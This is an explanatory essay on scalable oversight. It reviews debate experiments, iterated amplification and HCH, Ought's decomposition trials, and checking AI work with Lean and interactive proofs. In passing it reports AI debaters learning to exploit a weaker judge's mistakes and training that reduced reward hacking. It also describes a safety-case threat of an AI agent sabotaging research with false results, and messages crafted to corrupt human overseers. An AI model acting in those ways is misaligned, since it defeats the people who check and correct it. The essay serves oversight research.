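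Debate did help when judges could not read the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not seen. In each debate, two debaters could read the story and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Many of the debaters were from New York University's debating team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where a judge questioned a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

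The experiment used a scoring rule instead of a clock to represent the judge's limited time:

**score = log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds**

Raising the probability assigned to the right answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 points to a judge's score, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds. Judges ended debates after 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies after four, and a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. These figures are encouraging for efficiency, but judges were paid by the hour whatever their score, so the penalty shows when they thought it worth stopping but doesn't show how they would perform against a deadline.

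Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The transcripts had at most 900 words, which take less than four minutes to read. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges chose the true answer more often after debates but less often after consultancies. This suggests that on these questions the true answer was easier to argue for than the false one.

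### Missing information and missing concepts

The judges in these two experiments lacked information but already understood the concepts they needed. A judge asked why a character left a spaceship knows what leaving, wanting and lying are, even without having read the story. One genuine quotation can therefore settle the question in seconds. In terms of the earlier inequality, the learning time L<sub>k</sub> was close to zero, and debate reduced the review time r<sub>i</sub> because the debaters found the right sentence in a long text.

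That is useful for oversight. A reviewer who knows a programming language well may not have time to read a million lines of code, and a debate that leads to the right ten lines would save most of the work. The results therefore support debate for material that is too long to read, but they provide much less evidence about material that is too hard to understand. Michael and colleagues say they tested a limited kind of expertise gap, and Khan and colleagues note that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information.

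Khan and colleagues also warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Verifying quotations can't replace understanding when the dispute is about a concept, because a judge who can't follow an explanation of nilpotence gains little from knowing that the quotation is accurate.

More recent papers describe the hidden text as a weakness of the design. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of reasoning. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that a difference in information is a poor stand-in for a difference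 in ability. Both papers cite 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues with AI judges, in which debate helped much less when nothing was hidden.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and hid no text from the judges. They collected 507 people's judgements on ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates had three rounds with up to 100 words per turn, and took about two and a half minutes to read.

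Among the 92 people who judged the statement they had read about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy, in which people heard from a single persuasive expert, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement is real but small. Judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Judges who started with the wrong general belief about a subject improved most, from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right.

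One debate was about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely gave up on research into them. One debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that no one had developed aircraft that could reliably fly at such speeds commercially. Judges were told not to consult outside sources, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide whom to believe without the verified quotations that had helped judges in the story experiments.

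The experiment also tested whether people had learned something they could use again. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. They got 58.4% right, almost the same as the first group, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. That score is not clearly above chance either, so it is unclear how much they learned.

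This study comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar concepts than the story experiments, but it still tests mostly facts. A judge can decide whether Concorde existed without learning aerodynamics. Carro and colleagues describe the questions as structurally simple and say they are hard because of their specialised content, not because they require long chains of reasoning. They wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

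The experiments with human judges compare as follows:

| Experiment | What judges lacked | Limit on the judge | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time to read a whole story | 5 minutes per judgement | 74.8% with extracts only | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Access to a story | A penalty for each extra round | 74% with one expert | 84% |
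| Khan and colleagues | Access to a story | 900 words of transcript | 60% unaided, 78% with one expert | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about unfamiliar science and technology | 600 words of debate | 41.3% unaided, 48.8% with one expert | 57.6% |

Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 recruits based on their performance and gave them weeks of practice, whereas each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged a single debate. Some of the gap between 88% and 57.6% in the table may therefore come from judging skill rather than the hidden text.

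### AI judges who can see the whole problem

Researchers have tested harder reasoning mostly with weaker AI models, instead of people, as judges. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the strong model simply defended its solution.

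Debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The scores give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from fewer false approvals, whose rate fell by 7 to 10 points.

In the successes, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then work through that input. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. They summarised the criticism as if it were a witness's testimony. With only five combinations, it is a well-supported guess that success depends on these two conditions, and this may not hold for people.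 But a person with little time and an unfamiliar concept has good reason to behave like the judges in the failures.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If the same is true for human judges, they could stop after reading one answer and one criticism, which would save review time but not learning time.

Jiang and colleagues chose 620 expert-level questions, in subjects such as physics, biology and law, that were much too hard for the judges. On each question, two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The weak judges answered only 19.6% correctly on their own. After a debate they got 49.2%, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two models' answers. When they read two separate explanations instead of a debate, they got 57.0%.

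The best method scored 62.1%. It asked the two models to look for why they disagreed and to change their minds if persuaded. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so the judges contributed almost nothing. A judge who always believed the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. This may be a sensible way to use two honest advisers, but it works by removing the need for the judge to understand anything, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest.

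More able judges benefited more from hearing the two sides argue. The researchers' collaborative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. Debate seems to need a judge with some ability in the subject, just as claims 2 and 7 of the linear-algebra proof need a judge who can learn what the terms mean.

The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study fit this only roughly. When the researchers had not told the models to adopt any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model than Gemma, also appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 79.0%. Models also start out knowing more about these subjects than most people, so their results are a poor guide to how a human judge would do.

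### Training judges and giving them longer

Judges sometimes reach wrong verdicts through their own mistakes, which training could reduce. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round. They recommend more training for judges and suggest requiring another round whenever a judge wants to stop after the first or has just changed sides, so that the debaters can respond to the judge's latest reasoning. The best half of their judges were right in at least 90% of human debates.

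Deeper engagement takes more time, though. In the earlier example, five reviewers share 150 hours and 10,000 AI actions a week. If a careful judge spends an hour on each debate, as some of Barnes and colleagues' judges did, the team can judge 150 debates, covering 1.5% of the actions, and even an hour was not enough to make those physics debates reliable. Training is a better use of time, because a judge who has learned to spot a change of meaning can use that skill in every later debate, although it doesn't replace learning the concepts.

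An organisation could save the longer reviews for verdicts that the judge doubts. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data on people who had read debates, the most confident judgements, about 28% of the total, were right 75% of the time. Confidence is a less useful guide when judges are overconfident. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. A judge may be confident in a wrong verdict because they don't know that they are missing a concept.

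### What a safety case asks of the judge

How good human judgement has to be depends on what an organisation wants to do with it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI outline the argument that a developer might one day make for deploying an AI agent that carries out AI research inside the company. The danger they consider is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and would then have to show that:

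- it has become good at the debate game;
- being good at the game means it is mostly honest;
- it stays honest while in use; and
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

The second claim depends on the judge. The sketch relies on "good human input", meaning that people are accurate enough on the questions they answer during training. If judges reward convincing falsehoods, an agent can become excellent at debate without becoming honest. Research is also hard to judge because new results often come with new concepts. The sketch leaves the quality of human input for further work to establish, and experiments so far have established it mainly for questions that can be answered with a quotation.

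Early evidence on how debate affects training is mixed. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers want. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Both studies used AI feedback, so they don't show whether people could give feedback good enough for the safety case.

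Using several judges helps with some kinds of error. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% before the debate. This takes three times as much human time. Voting corrects mistakes that judges make independently, such as overlooking a sentence. But if a debate depends on a concept that none of the three has had time to learn, they may all find the same wrong argument convincing, and the majority will be wrong.

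## Can people who each have little time solve a hard problem together?

Decomposition, unlike voting, gives each person a different question, so a group might solve a problem that no member has time to work through. The best-known proposals come from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed debate. In these proposals, each person works for a fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes or a day, and the group handles harder problems by adding people.

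### Iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification* is a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed for tasks that are too large for a person to do or to judge. It repeats a cycle:

1. A person receives a question and asks a fixed number of smaller questions, one after another.
2. Copies of the current AI answer them.
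3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the AI to give that answer directly, without the person's help.
5. The person tackles harder questions with the improved AI.

At first the AI answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions. The AI learns to copy those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

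In one test, a table listed a successor for each of 64 items, and the AI had to say which item it would reach by starting at a given item and following the table up to 63 times. A 40-step question can be split into two 20-step questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first. An AI that can answer three-step questions can therefore be used to answer seven-step ones, and further rounds of training extend this to 15, 31 and 63 steps.

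A hand-written program replaced the person in these tests. The AI learned this task and four others almost as quickly as it would have from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

But no step in such a task requires a new idea, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose real problems. They expect that people can, because organisations often outperform individuals. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, copies of the AI could separately estimate costs, delays and the effects on different passengers. The copies don't need to be efficient, because the group only has to do a little better than one copy alone, and they have no office politics. However, a human planning team has the advantage that its engineers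 and accountants learned their subjects long before the project began.

### A large group with 15 minutes each

*Factored cognition* is the more general idea of solving hard problems through many small, mostly independent contributions. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with the help of 100 copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer seems to arrive immediately. Each copy can in turn have the help of 100 more copies, and so on.

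Although nobody in the group thinks for more than 15 minutes, the total time grows a hundredfold with each added level of assistants. One level provides about 25 hours of work, two provide about 2,500, and three provide about 250,000, which is more than a century of full-time work.

Christiano's idealised version is called *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what Hugh would say if he had the same machine. Each imitated Hugh can consult further imitations, which produces a tree of Hughs. The tree, which nobody would actually build, describes the judgement that a trained AI is supposed to approximate.

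In *weak HCH*, each Hugh can only ask questions and receive answers. In *strong HCH*, the Hughs can also talk to one another directly and share an external memory. Christiano usually means the strong version, according to Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views.

If each person has a time limit T, nobody in the tree can learn a concept whose learning time L(c) is greater than T. Adding people increases the group's total oversight budget but not T. Someone with 15 minutes can't learn a concept that takes 20 hours, whether the tree contains a hundred people or a million. The group can use such a concept only if it finds a way to divide the work so that no one has to understand the concept.

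### Why Christiano wanted short tasks

Short tasks make training data more practical to collect. The 24,000 decisions in the hardest of the toy tasks would have taken a person 4,000 hours at ten minutes each, or 96 years of full-time work at one eight-hour day each. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples than the toy ones.

Christiano's other reason was security. A clever argument or a threat might corrupt one person, who could then pass the harmful message on to others in the tree. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano hopes to break questions into pieces simpler than the simplest message that could corrupt a person.

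The limit on each person sometimes has to be much tighter than 15 minutes. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes people who can read whatever they like in the time they have from people who see only messages from a small, fixed set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10<sup>30</sup> probably would not. In ordinary English, such messages would be about ten and 38 words long.

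Someone who reads only ten words at a time is hard to manipulate but also hard to teach. Saunders points out that a table listing the right response to every message could replace such a person. People often know how to do something, such as translate a sentence, without being able to explain how, and the group loses this knowledge when no one sees the whole task. Shortening the messages therefore makes the group safer but gives it less human judgement to draw on.

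### People who live for one day

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared such a group to the Chinese Room, challenged Christiano to explain how people who each exist for one day could together invent Hessian-free optimisation. The people are intelligent, but each starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening.

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The *Hessian* is a table of how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change, which helps in deciding how far to move each one. For a network with a million parameters, this table has a trillion entries, too many to be practical. Hessian-free optimisation uses the information in the table without writing it out. To invent this method, someone has to know enough calculus to see both why the table is useful and how to avoid computing it.

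Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it is hard to explain by analogy. A second derivative can be compared to acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without real knowledge of calculus use the method in a design. If one existed, he doubted that people who didn't know calculus would find it. The group might still produce the method by carrying out the steps of some very intelligent program, but he thought its members would understand no more than a dog trained to operate a computer.

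His second point, about oversight, was that even if the group invented the method, none of its members could tell whether someone was using it for good or ill. Good intentions can only guide decisions that a person understands, so a group of good people can carry out a harmful plan without any of them noticing.

This second point now matters more than the first. AI systems can invent algorithms, as the minimum spanning tree example showed, so inventing them doesn't require a huge group of people. But someone still has to judge what the AI invents, and a reviewer who has one day to do it is in much the same position as Yudkowsky's one-day people.

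Christiano agreed that well-meaning people could together carry out a harmful process. In his view, harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and the aim is to start with weak agents free of these and combine them without introducing any. He also thought that people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces.

The two agreed on some of the difficulties but not on how serious they were. Christiano thought they disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed. He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then run experiments. Hessian-free optimisation was unsuitable for these experiments because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

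Zhu considers a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus have to design a rocket. Weak HCH would probably struggle, but in strong HCH the shared memory could hold the knowledge while people worked on it like ants in a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail. At best, this answers only Yudkowsky's first point, because an ant doesn't know what the colony is doing and so can't object to it.

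The FAQ also argues that hard insights are chains of easier ones. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the proof take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove it in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

However, this describes a thinker who learns continuously for two billion years. Dividing the same time into single days would take 730 billion people, each of whom would have to start again from arithmetic. Earlier people could write textbooks for later ones, but each person would have only a day to learn from them and do something new, whereas a real mathematician has decades.

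### Why one long-lived thinker might do better

Rafael Harth's analysis helps explain what people might lose because of the time limit. It begins with the example of multiplying 12 by 17 in one's head. Many people first think of 10 × 17 = 170, then of 2 × 17 = 34, and add the two to get 204. In Harth's terms, each of these thoughts comes from a cognitive primitive, a mental step that feels immediate.

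In *Intuition*, Harth explains expert intuition in the same way. A chess professional has primitives for recognising promising positions, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had one that could immediately suggest the form of a solution. People usually develop such primitives by seeing a great many examples, which takes far longer than anyone in HCH has. A group could start with experts and use their existing primitives, but it couldn't add many more.

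The multiplication example also shows that decomposition is part of ordinary thinking, since one mental step produced the subproblem 10 × 17 and another solved it. Harth compares a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with a single person who has a hundred years. Both decompose the problem, so something else must explain why the person with a hundred years seems likely to get further. Harth identifies two differences, the *alternating problem* and the *translation problem*.

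The alternating problem is that a person with an hour can switch between asking questions and using the answers only a limited number of times. This matters because an answer often changes which question is worth asking next. For example, someone who needs a microphone for a video call might think about where to get one, realise that their phone has one, and then ask whether the call would work on the phone. A long-lived thinker can change direction like this millions of times.

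Harth models this by assuming that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress made so far. If f(t) is the progress after t questions, starting at 1, then:

**f(t) = f(t − 1) + c × f(t − 1) = (1 + c)<sup>t</sup>**

Suppose the person with an hour asks 60 questions, one a minute, and c is 0.1. The long-lived thinker asks a million questions but can give each so little attention that its answer is worth a thousandth as much, so c is 0.0001. The first row of the table gives their progress in Harth's model. The second gives their progress if each answer adds c to the total, regardless of earlier progress.

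| What an answer adds | 60 questions, c = 0.1 | A million questions, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| A fraction c of current progress | about 300 | about 10<sup>43</sup> |
| A fixed amount c | 7 | 101 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from assuming that progress compounds. Without that assumption, the long-lived thinker gets about 14 times as far, which is roughly what would be expected from about 17 times as much work.

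The gap also depends heavily on c. Sixty questions would reach 10<sup>43</sup> if each answer multiplied progress by about 5.3 instead of 1.1. A multiplier that large could be plausible in HCH, where thousands of people may have worked on each answer. Nobody has measured c, and Harth describes the model as approximate because progress on real problems is very uneven.

Harth doubts that answers stay as valuable when problems get harder. Asking how to make the denominator real almost solves a routine exercise like simplifying 1/(a + bi). Asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step toward solving the exercise about nilpotent operators in the previous section. Someone trying to find out whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes makes very little progress by asking about the smallest proven gap between primes. To ask a better question, they would first have to understand the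 problem better.

The person could ask the rest of the tree which question to ask. Harth replies that finding the perfect questions is probably about as hard as solving the problem, since good questions tend to come from earlier answers. When Harth got stuck, it was for lack of a new angle on the whole problem rather than the answer to a subproblem.

### What gets lost between people

The translation problem is that one person can use what another has learned only if it is written down. A group might spend 1,000 hours on a subquestion, but the person who asked it receives only the final answer, not the skills the group built up.

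Someone answering a subquestion may also discover something important to the overall problem without recognising it, because they don't know what the overall problem is. Harth believes that one of the central ideas in the essay sequence containing this analysis began as a footnote. In an HCH tree, someone writing a short answer might have left that footnote out.

Asking for advice also becomes harder as the work proceeds. At the beginning, a person can ask how best to approach the problem. Later they also have to explain what they have found so far, which takes time on both sides. Strong HCH's pointers to earlier work would help people recover missing context, but Harth thinks they would do little about the other difficulties.

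Harth therefore put an 85% probability on Ought failing to demonstrate something roughly as hard as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. The prediction applied to a structure like strong HCH, with participants who were unfamiliar with the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before the analysis, Harth would have said 50% to 60%.

Ought's list of projects includes no such demonstration, so the prediction appears to have come true, but this is weak evidence for Harth's explanation. One commenter hadn't expected a small group to solve such exercises without extra techniques, such as reusing earlier work or automating some steps, and didn't think Ought had expected it either. A much larger or partly automated group might still succeed.

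Harth thinks debate avoids most of these objections because highly capable AI debaters choose how to divide the problem. The judge doesn't have to find good questions or alternate between asking and solving. Debaters must still put their arguments into words, so part of the translation problem remains, and the judge still has little time to learn new primitives.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

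From September to November 2018, Ought tested a simpler way to divide work, a game called relay programming in which people take ten-minute turns working on one programming problem. Buck Shlegeris had proposed the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment with advice from Owain Evans. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

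The first player received only the puzzle. Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and work on the program in an online editor before someone new took over. The relay ended when a player found the correct answer. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle.

Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, solving four in about 47 hours of total work. That is nearly 12 hours per solved puzzle, but comparing it with the 20 to 90 minutes one person needs alone is unfair to the relay. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, so players may have stopped work on those before one person would have finished.

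One participant later wrote that a turn sometimes began with a ten-page document and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and what others had tried took the whole ten-minute turn. The participant made the most progress when a previous player had left a small task that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

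Suppose reading the notes takes eight minutes. A ten-minute turn then leaves two minutes for new work, so a puzzle that needs an hour of new work takes 30 turns, or five hours. With hour-long turns, the same puzzle takes two turns and less than an hour and a half in total. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, the ten-minute relay stops making progress. Shlegeris had guessed that the game would be impossible with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns.

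Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next person, which Ought listed among the strategies that seemed helpful. But in the longest relay, where 41 players worked on one puzzle for almost seven hours in total, an error in a single line of code was still there at the end. To find it in ten minutes, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and a large program that other people had written.

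The organisers concluded only that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Ought also noted that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it was hard to know whether decomposition had caused the failures. Goldhaber later said that the problems, the teams or the software could have been responsible.

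### Ought's experiments with trees

In the relay, every player could see the whole problem. Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions that were closer to HCH. In these, seven to ten people broke questions into trees, and each person saw only a small part. Most were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each step.

A question that would take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Participants already had the reading skills they needed, so most of the extra time presumably went on dividing the work and communicating. Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and decided that limiting how much text they could read and write might work better.

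In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers and had them evaluate answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that interesting tasks needed extremely large trees. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review but could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each started a new round, in which another judge chose between the experts' answers.

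These trees could also become very large. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 separate assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Even if each assignment had a 99% chance of being completed correctly, the chance that all 195 were correct would have been only about one in seven. Ought began giving the same assignment to several people and taking a vote.

It also introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one branch of the tree. Debate keeps the judge's work short in essentially the same way. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, even for reviews that an ordinary reader could understand.

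*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, which Evans posted in January 2020, reported that people who checked arguments one step at a time could identify some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the method was unreliable even for arguments with only one to five steps. A reader who could find nothing more recent asked whether this was Ought's final report on the experiments.

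Ought then moved from human participants towards language models. It had already trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break factual questions into searches, and the system answered about 30% of a set of complex questions correctly. The latest projects Ought lists, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. So Ought never really tested whether a large group of people with little time could solve a problem that required concepts none of them knew.

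### Decomposition with language models

Language models make decomposition much easier to test. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares several methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one method, a model reasons step by step in a single response. In another, called plan-and-execute, it divides the problem into subtasks and then makes a separate call to solve each one.

| Method | Correct answers | Average tokens used | Average calls to the model |
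|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 33.1% | 106 | 1 |
| Reason step by step | 93.2% | 396 | 1 |
| Plan and execute | 92.3% | 2,443 | 5.1 |

Dividing the work between calls used about six times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) as step-by-step reasoning and gave no improvement. The large gain came from letting the model reason at all. This fits Harth's view that ordinary thinking already consists of breaking problems into parts, and that one thinker may do this more efficiently than several who have to pass messages.

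However, the problems were easy enough for one call to handle, whereas HCH is for problems too large for any one person. Each call also received the original question and the results of earlier subtasks, which is much more context than HCH would usually give a worker. The result shows the drawbacks of unnecessary decomposition, but it is weak evidence about problems that nobody could solve alone.

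Separating tasks can have advantages too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that surrounding a problem with irrelevant material, such as a second, unrelated problem in the same message, can shorten a model's reasoning. A worker who sees only one subtask avoids this distraction, if whoever divided the work correctly judged what was irrelevant.

Neither experiment limits how much a worker can learn, because the workers are language models, which start every task with the knowledge they gained in training. A tree of models can use calculus from the first call. Decomposition may therefore be a good way to organise AI systems' work, but it doesn't help a person in the tree who has never studied calculus and has 15 minutes to judge a step that depends on it.

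## Can people oversee AI work that they do not understand?

A judge who has 15 minutes and does not know calculus can still reach a sound verdict on a step that depends on calculus, if there is other evidence of whether the step is correct. For AI work, that evidence might come from software that checks a proof, tests that wrong answers usually fail, a second AI system, close study of a sample, or debate. All of these can save the judge time, but they differ greatly in how much the judge still has to understand.

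### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Someone first has to *formalise* the argument by writing it in a language the program can read, including the steps that authors normally skip as obvious. For a major theorem this used to take years, but AI systems can now do it in days.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into checking it, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of Claude formalised a simplified version of Wiles's proof in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of Lean code. At one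 line a second, a person would need about 3,600 hours just to read the code.

People do not have to understand a formal proof if software can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of one such project, says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and AI agents wrote the rest of the mathematics. The code has no comments, and according to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. Lean still accepted the whole proof, as did a second checker that other programmers wrote independently. The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample. If both had missed the error, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but they could not have used it in the finished proof.

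Two months later, the company Axiom Math formalised a far longer argument, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the classification theorem lists them all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean.

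| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original human proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages |
| Time the AI agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | About 13 million lines | About 43 million lines |
| What a person must read to know what the theorem says | One line | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

### Reading the statement

No checker can do the part in the last row of the table. The Lean reference manual says that Lean's check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches what people intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs. A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup>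 + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* point out that a theorem can be *vacuous*, meaning its conditions never hold, so anything follows from them. A proof that a program never leaks a password "for every input of negative length" would pass the checker, but it would protect no one because no input has negative length.

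A person who knows school algebra can read the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. The statement of the classification is much harder to read because it has to define every group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones. Reading the 5,600 crucial lines at a minute each would take 93 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence that no group is missing, since a statement that left one out would be false and have no proof. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because an overly broad definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

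Readers can also assume that a computer has checked more than it has. About 290 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a busy reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily think so. The checker can also have faults. One that was fixed in July 2026 would have let a malicious program get any theorem accepted (Lean, 2026).

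Most AI work has no formal statement to check. Proving that the bank program in the earlier example never lets a balance fall below zero would rule out the race condition without anyone tracing the 70 possible orders of steps. It would not show that the program charges the right customer unless the statement to be proved included that too. Whether a research plan is wise, or a summary fair, depends on what people want, and a proof checker can't supply that information. The discussion of the post *Human-AI Complementarity* describes people as by definition the source of information about human values.

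### Checks that a false claim will probably fail

A person can sometimes test a claim without following the argument for it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of such tests justifies accepting what an AI says. The paper calls this "verifiability without transparency", because the person never sees how the AI reached its answer.

The AI makes a claim, which then stays fixed. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each successful check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

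Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass changes it as follows:

**new evidence = old evidence ÷ (1 − c(1 − q))**

The person accepts a claim only when the evidence for it reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below δ. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

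If q is one half and the person makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence and each failure reduces it to zero. For a false claim, this is at best a fair double-or-nothing bet. A gambler who starts with £1 and keeps staking everything at even odds has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching £32. The proof uses the same reasoning, and it holds however the AI adapts its answers and whenever the person stops.

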